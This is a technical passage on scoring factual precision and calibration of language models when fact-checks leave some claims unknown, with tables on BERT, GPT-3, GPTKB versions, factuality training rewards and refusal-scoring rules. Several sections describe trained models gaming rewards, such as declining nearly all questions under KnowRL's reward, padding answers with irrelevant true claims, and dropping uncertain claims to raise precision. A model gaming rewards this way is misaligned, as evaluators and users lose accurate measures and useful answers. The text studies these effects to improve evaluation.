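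The researchers then built YAGO3-TC, a set of 28,364 triples that two of the models had scored highly. They labelled some by rule and had crowd workers check the rest. Only 2,976 were labelled true, and on this set the models were overconfident. But a triple counted as false whenever too few workers marked it true, so some true but poorly documented facts may have been labelled false, making the models look more overconfident than they were. The workers accepted 96 of 100 known facts that the researchers had mixed in, but facts already in a database are probably easier to confirm than missing ones.

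### Confidence thresholds on missing facts

Veseli and colleagues tested the same assumption with the language model BERT. For each relation, they ranked BERT's predictions about facts already in Wikidata by probability and chose the lowest threshold that kept precision at 90%. They then applied the threshold to BERT's predictions about missing facts and had people judge 50 of those above it.

| Relation | Known facts recovered at 90% precision | Missing facts with a prediction above the threshold | Precision on missing facts, plausible counted as true |
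|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 23% | 28% | 90% |
| Native language | 79% | 86% | 82% |
| Spoken language | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Headquarters | 4% | 8% | 82% |
| Language of film | 29% | 37% | 76% |
| Developer | 11% | 2% | 62% |
| Manufacturer | 15% | 0.8% | 22% |

With 50 predictions per relation, a relation with a true precision of 90% could score 82% by chance. The results for film language, developers and manufacturers are too low to be explained by chance in this way. For manufacturers, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 35%.

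Veseli and colleagues attribute the differences to what each relation requires. A person's name often indicates their language or citizenship, even if the person is missing from Wikidata. No such pattern links a product to its manufacturer, so the model needs to have seen that fact in training. How well known the subjects are doesn't explain the results by itself, since only 8% of the people in the citizenship sample had an English Wikipedia article, compared with 74% of the subjects in the developer sample.

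A threshold is therefore specific to a model and a set of facts. It carries over to the missing facts only if confidence means the same thing for them as for the known ones. A sharp drop in the share of facts above the threshold, from known to missing facts, may be a sign of low precision, and checking for it requires no new labels. The two middle columns show such a drop for manufacturers and developers, the two relations with the lowest precision. Seven relations are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator should be suspicious when this happens.

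Success is harder to demonstrate than failure when confidence is tested on facts that are hard to check, because the test itself relies on incomplete evidence. The 90% figure for citizenship includes many plausible guesses, and the evidence alone supports only 52%. The collapse for manufacturers, by contrast, hardly depends on the unknown labels.

In the GPT-3 follow-up, Veseli and colleagues used the probability of the first token of each answer as the confidence. They chose thresholds in the range where precision on known facts was 75% to 95%. On missing facts, precision ranged from 14% for capitals to 100% for official languages. Precision for developers was 94%, much higher than with BERT, but for countries of origin it was only 30%.

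A test on known facts can be badly misleading, as the example of capitals shows. GPT-3 could recover 19% of the known capitals at 95% precision, but Wikidata already had about 111,000 statements about capitals and only 973 suitable subjects without one. These subjects were probably unusual places, and some may have had no capital.

Adding a web search result to the question made GPT-3's confidence less useful. At 90% precision, GPT-3 recovered 70% of known native languages without search results and none with them. For a person named Andrei Krasilnikov, the search returned a profile that listed several languages, and GPT-3 gave Spanish, French, English and Russian as his native languages. Wikidata lists only Russian. Misleading search results caused more of these confident errors than helpful results prevented.

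### Confidence in single claims within long answers

Studies from 2026 assign a confidence to each claim in a long answer, but most measure calibration with only two labels. A claim that nobody can settle then counts as an error, or the study doesn't explain how it was handled.

Abbasli and colleagues want a claim's confidence to match the probability that evidence supports it, which is different from the probability that it is true. A model might be right to give a 95% chance that an obscure chemist taught in Leeds and only a 20% chance that a web search would confirm it. If the evaluator counts unconfirmed claims as false, the 95% figure looks overconfident, although it may more accurately describe what the model has learned.

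Liu and Wang train their system, CURE, to state a confidence above 80% for supported claims, about 50% for inconclusive ones and near zero for unsupported ones. But their evaluation uses *VERISCORE*'s two labels, so inconclusive claims count as wrong. Suppose 30% of a model's claims are inconclusive and it gives each of them exactly 50%, while its confidence in the other claims is perfect. Its ECE would be 15 points, even though its confidences match the training targets.

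This may explain part of CURE's results. Training Llama 3.1 8B with CURE raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67 on *FactBench*. On biographies, where many claims are hard to confirm, it raised precision from 46% to 66% but worsened ECE from 12 to 19 points. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better ECE on biographies to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence.

*Only Say What You Know* trains models to leave out uncertain material. It labels each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that search results support, so an unknown claim counts against a step as much as a refuted one. The model then learns to write its answer from the reliable steps. This made the final answers of three Qwen3 models 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the missing text was probably true but hard to confirm. The main score doesn't measure that loss because it gives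 credit only for supported claims.

Fan and colleagues allow their judge to answer "not enough information" when it compares a claim with Wikipedia, but they report every claim as correct or incorrect. They count all 11 claims in the biography of Rory Byrne as incorrect. Wikipedia clearly contradicts the claim that he is an architect, so that claim is a confirmed error. But Wikipedia may not mention an award that the biography names, in which case a strict judge would label that claim unknown, even though it is probably invented too.

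The effect of high confidence in false claims is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Abbasli and colleagues' method had an ECE of 41 points for GPT-4o there, compared with less than one on trivia questions. GPT-4o stated the misconceptions fluently and with high confidence, so the method also assigned them high confidence. The researchers conclude that confidence alone isn't enough for such questions and that a system needs outside evidence or another way to probe the answer.

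### Why low confidence does not make a prediction false

Labelling unknown predictions false when the model's confidence is low can mislabel true ones. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its predictions at 30% confidence are true, and this rule would label all of those false. If it isn't calibrated, the evaluator doesn't know how many labels are wrong.

The rule would also make the calibration test circular. If confident unknown predictions count as true and low-confidence ones as false, confidence will appear to match the labels because it determined them. In the earlier example, the confident error rate would be 5%, its lowest possible value, however many of the confident unknown predictions were actually false.

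Inconsistent answers give somewhat more information. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so at least two had to be wrong. The precision of those three predictions is therefore at most 33%, but this doesn't show which of them to label false. The reasoning also only works for relations that have a single value. When Fan and colleagues asked which award Byrne had received, the model named two different gold medals, and a real architect could have won both.

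Confidence is useful for choosing which predictions to check first, and it can make a sample of human labels more informative. But the people who assign those labels shouldn't see the confidence scores. Safavi and colleagues found that people completed triples faster and more accurately when they saw calibrated confidence scores, with average accuracy per triple rising from 89.7% to 92.2%. This helps when filling a database, but in an evaluation the scores could influence the labels that are supposed to test them.

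## Comparing and rewarding models on three-way labels

A confidence score helps a user decide which of a model's answers to doubt. Someone choosing between two models usually wants one overall score for each, but with three labels, which model scores higher can depend on how the score is calculated.

### A ranking that depends on the formula

Suppose a judge labels 100 predictions by each of two models:

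| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True / false / unknown | 60 / 5 / 35 | 70 / 12 / 18 |
| Strict precision | 60% | 70% |
| Decided-only precision | 92% | 85% |
| Precision bounds | 60% to 95% | 70% to 88% |

Model B leads by ten points on strict precision, and model A leads by seven on decided-only precision. The bounds overlap, so we can't tell from the labels which model made more true predictions.

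If the same share of each model's unknown predictions is true, A is ahead when that share is above 10/17, or 59%. If the shares can differ, B is certainly ahead when fewer than 10 of A's 35 unknown predictions are true, and A is certainly ahead when more than 28 are. An evaluator with time for a few dozen checks should therefore start with A's unknown predictions.

The evaluator can also ignore any unknown prediction that both models made, because it is either true for both or false for both. Without this step, A could be anywhere from 28 points behind B to 25 points ahead. If the models share 15 unknown predictions, the range shrinks to between 13 points behind and 10 ahead.

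### Three models' encyclopedias

In LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski compared about 120,000 articles from each of GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model started from the subject Vannevar Bush and then followed its own links, so only 7.3% of the subjects appear in all three collections. The judge checked articles on 1,000 shared subjects, then articles on 1,000 subjects from each model's own collection. The scores cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article.

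| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subjects: decided-only precision | 98.5% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Shared subjects: strict precision | 88.6% | 85.8% | 79.1% |
| Own subjects: decided-only precision | 97.8% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Own subjects: strict precision | 78.6% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

The models rank in the same order on every precision measure, but the gaps between them vary. On separately chosen subjects, DeepSeek led Llama by 1.4 points on decided-only precision and by 13.1 points on strict precision. Nearly all of the lead on strict precision comes from Llama's larger share of unknown claims. Ignoring the averaging by article, about 4% of each model's claims were false, while roughly 19% of DeepSeek's and 31% of Llama's were unknown. The upper bound on precision is therefore about 96% for both models.

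Llama's choice of subjects probably explains only part of the gap. On shared subjects, where the judge used the same Wikipedia articles for both models, DeepSeek still led by 6.7 points on strict precision. Llama must have written more claims on these subjects that Wikipedia doesn't settle, but the scores don't show whether those claims were obscure facts or made up.

When models choose their own subjects, a model can score well by writing about well-documented ones. Comparing models on shared subjects removes that advantage, but 94% of the shared subjects have a Wikipedia article, compared with about 72% of the models' own. Scores on the shared subjects are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle obscure ones.

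### Three versions of GPTKB

GPTKB is a series of databases whose triples all come from OpenAI's models. Both the models and the checks changed across its three versions, so the apparent steady progress in the published results may partly reflect the different checks.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the triples | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
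| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | Not reported | 1.0% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Evidence | Five search snippets | Web search | Web search |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 70B | Automated, modelled on version 1 | A person who also saw a description of the subject |
| Triples checked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

Decided-only precision, which excludes predictions labelled "unknown", is 82% for version 1, 79% for version 1.5 and 98% for version 2.0. Version 1.5 looks slightly worse than version 1 by this measure, although its strict precision is 44 points higher. Version 1's bounds of 31% to 93% contain version 1.5's entire range of 75.5% to 80.5%.

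Some of the rise in true triples probably reflects better models. In the paper on version 1, Hu and colleagues compared three models on similar numbers of entities. Web evidence confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. A stronger model can double the true share even when the labels stay the same.

The rise in false triples is harder to explain. *GPTKB v1.5* doesn't define "false" and refers readers to the method of version 1, which added "false" to an existing prompt with the labels "entailed", "plausible" and "implausible", also without defining it. Version 1.5 reports no "implausible" triples, and its three shares add up to 100%, so the automated check must have given any implausible or undecidable triples one of the remaining labels.

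A manual check of 100 triples from version 1.5 found 75 correct and 14 incorrect, leaving 11 undecidable. If the automated judge called some undecidable triples false, 19.5% overstates the share that the evidence refutes. The manual check suggests that much of the 19.5% is real error, but the earlier comparison of three judges on version 2.0 showed that the choice of judge can have a very large effect.

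Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, summarise version 1.5 as 75% accurate and call this much lower than the results on popular benchmarks, mentioning GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Every MMLU question has an answer key, so no answer can be labelled unknown, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference doesn't estimate how much the benchmark exaggerates the model's knowledge.

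*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a short description of each entity, visible to both the model and the automated judge, to distinguish, for example, Munich the city from *Munich* the 2005 film. With the descriptions, the judge labelled 92.8% of triples true and 0.5% false, compared with 80.0% true and 7.7% false without them.

Showing the judge the description is reasonable because it identifies which Munich a triple is about. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the method that this could bias the judge. Versions 1 and 1.5 had no descriptions, so it is fairer to compare version 1.5's 75.5% with the 80.0% than with the 94.5%. That makes the improvement 4.5 points instead of 19, though the two scores still come from different judges.

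The prompt also changed between versions. Version 1's prompt suggested that the model might know 50 to 100 or more facts about a very popular subject, while version 2.0's suggested 25 to 50 or more. A model that needs fewer facts can leave out the ones it is least sure of. To measure progress across the series, an evaluator would have to draw new samples from all three versions and have one judge assess them with the same labels and the same kind of evidence.

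### What each precision score rewards

Developers train models to raise their scores, so a scoring rule also influences what later models write. Model A could improve its scores in several ways without learning anything:

| Change to model A's answers | True / false / unknown | Strict precision | Decided-only precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 5 / 35 | 60% | 92% |
| Replace the false claims with claims nobody can check | 60 / 0 / 40 | 60% | 100% |
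| Leave out every unknown claim | 60 / 5 / 0 | 92% | 92% |
| Keep only the ten safest claims | 10 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 100% |

Decided-only precision does not discourage a model from making claims that nobody can check. Making up someone's childhood hobby does not lower the score, although making up their birthplace may.

Strict precision discourages correct but obscure claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the probability that the evidence supports it is higher than the model's current precision. Suppose a claim is 95% likely to be true, but a search would find support for only a fifth of true claims like it. The chance of finding support is 19%, so a model with a strict precision of 60% gets a higher expected score by leaving the claim out. If 21 of model A's 35 unknown claims are true, leaving out all 35 would raise its score by 32 points, but readers would lose 21 true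 statements.

Both scores favour models that state fewer facts. For version 2.0 of GPTKB, Hu and colleagues asked three models for facts about 100 entities and checked 200 of their triples by hand. GPT-5-nano had the highest share of true triples, 86.5%, but produced a median of only 8 per entity. GPT-5.1 had a share of 83.5% and a median of 47. That is roughly 39 true triples per entity, compared with 7 for GPT-5-nano. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 because they wanted a large database.

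### Five training methods on one benchmark

Some researchers have tried to design training rewards that avoid these shortcuts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a reward based on precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed. Their method, FactGRPO, instead scores each answer as

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR,

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. They reported that precision rose by an average of 23.1 points on six tests, with 23% more supported claims per answer.

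In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and those of four other methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH). The original papers used different models, data, judges and scores. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the trained models with the original on four tests: 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions, about 490 biographies and about 250 other requests for facts.

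No method gave a substantial gain over the original model. Two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies and only after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. FactGRPO raised a combined score for precision and the number of supported claims from 0.325 to 0.342. FAITH raised precision from 28% to 37%, but its biographies averaged 0.6 claims each. On TruthfulQA, FAITH was about 25 points less accurate than the original model, and FactGRPO about 18 points less.

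These results don't show that the original papers were wrong, because the researchers trained each method once, usually with less computation than the original work. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated only a small set of added parameters. In that run, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the original paper reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

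The experiments do show that an answer can earn a high reward without giving any information about the person in the question. Chen and colleagues had added the relevance term after an early model answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing facts about immigration law. But the term has a weight of only 0.1 in the settings that Amatya and colleagues used. They trained one version without it and asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward, where the maximum is just under 1. With the relevance term, the answer could have lost at most 0.1 for being irrelevant, and a second run that included the term produced similar results.

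True but irrelevant claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length, but the training doesn't seem to have made them much more common. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims per biography for the original model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. On the other requests for facts, it removed 4.0 for the original model and 4.4 for FactGRPO.

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other requests. These drops are probably overestimates, because when the two annotators in the 300-claim audit agreed on whether an "irrelevant" label was correct, they confirmed it only 55% of the time.

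FAITH has the opposite problem because it learned from very short answers. Its answers to the requests for facts contained an average of 0.1 claims, compared with 29 for the original model. Excluding answers without claims, as described earlier, raises FAITH's precision from 0.101 to 0.781 and moves it from last place to first, ahead of the original model's 0.618.

A score that excludes refusals can rise even when the model gives fewer correct answers, as happened with KnowRL. Its published accuracy on SimpleQA counts only the questions that the model tried to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and found that this score rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after it, close to the published gain. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two, or from 1.8% to 0.4% of all 500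 questions.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. This helps explain why the model ended up declining at least 97% of the questions in four of the researchers' training runs. In a run that followed the paper's full training procedure, it declined only about 0.2%, so the reward doesn't inevitably lead to a model that declines almost every question.

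### How short-answer tests score a refusal

Tests with an answer key have no unknown answers, but their designers still have to decide how to score a refusal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used tests, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer. Since a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing never lowers a model's score.

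A penalty for wrong answers can make declining score better than guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for declining. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p − k(1 − p) on average, so answering scores better than declining only if p is above k/(k + 1). The paper sets k at 4, which makes the threshold 80%. It doesn't give the products this scoring rule, so the score reflects how they normally behave.

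Other common scores have thresholds too, even when their formulas include no explicit penalty:

| Score | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | The model's current accuracy on attempted questions |
| F1, used by *SimpleQA Verified* and *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Half the model's current F1 |
| Omniscience Index, used by *AA-Omniscience* | 50% |
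| KnowRL's training reward | 67% |
| Penalty of 4 for a wrong answer | 80% |

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and its graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. It ranks models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. With c correct answers and m attempts on n questions, F1 is 2c/(n + m). One more attempt, with probability p of being correct, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average only if p is above half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60% therefore gains on average from any guess with a better than 30% chance of being right.

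In the results published in September 2025, which were graded by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on both kinds of accuracy. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) uses the same test and the same three grades, but its grader is Qwen3-32B, so its scores may not be directly comparable. When Amatya and colleagues regraded their TruthfulQA answers with another model, up to a third of the grades changed.

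In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the order of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 depends on the metric. On the test of knowledge from memory, o3 had an accuracy of 57.0%, and GPT-5's other scores imply about 55.7%. On attempted questions, GPT-5 led by 64.3% to 58.2%, and it also led on F1. The figures imply that GPT-5 declined about 13% of the questions and o3 about 2%. GPT-5 gave slightly fewer correct answers, but its share of wrong answers was about ten percentage points lower.

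Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, penalise errors directly. Their test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and the instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The Omniscience Index is

100 × (correct − incorrect)/all questions,

so declined and partly correct answers count as zero. They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right.

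When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 on its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36%, had the highest index, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate of 26% implies an index of about −6, better than GPT-5's. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the formula would affect their successors' scores in the same way.

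Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rank highly on the index by declining every question. It would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Publishing accuracy next to the index would expose a model that declined them all.

A similar penalty could work for long answers, with each true claim scoring 1, each false claim −k and each unknown claim 0. Model A scores 60 − 5k and model B scores 70 − 12k. B leads by 58 to 55 if k is 1, and A leads by 40 to 22 if k is 4. The ranking changes at k = 10/7, or about 1.4, so the evaluator should choose k before seeing the results, based on how much harm a false claim would do. A model can still add unlimited unknown claims without penalty, and longer answers have more chances to earn points.

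### A reporting template

Each score can mislead in a different way, so a report should include enough information for readers to calculate the one they need. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates alongside scores that account for relevance. The template below adds the unknown labels and the evidence. In its hypothetical example, the evaluator asked models A and B for biographies of the same 25 people.

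| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests declined | 5 of 25 (20%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Claims per answer | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| True / false / unknown | 60 / 5 / 35 | 70 / 12 / 18 |
| Strict precision | 60% | 70% |
| Decided-only precision | 92% | 85% |
| Precision bounds | 60% to 95% | 70% to 88% |
| Evidence and date | Wikipedia article and up to five web pages per person, collected on 1 December 2026 | Same |
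| Rule for silence | Unknown, unless the source is a complete list | Same |

The first three rows show that model A produced 2.4 supported claims per request and model B produced 2.8, a difference that neither kind of precision shows. The evaluator should also state how many opinions or irrelevant claims were removed from each model's output before scoring, how the score treats answers without claims, and whether the averages are taken over claims or over articles.

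The judge's errors need a table of their own. Suppose people recheck 40 of the "true" labels, all 17 "false" labels and 40 of the "unknown" labels, without seeing what the judge chose:

| Judge's label | People: true | People: false | People: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (40) | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| False (17) | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Unknown (40) | 3 | 1 | 36 |

People upheld only 13 of the 17 refutations. If the four mistaken refutations were all about model B, its false claims would fall from 12 to 8, and its decided-only precision would rise to about 90%, close to A's. The evaluator should publish a separate table for each model, because a combined table doesn't show whether the judge treated the models alike.
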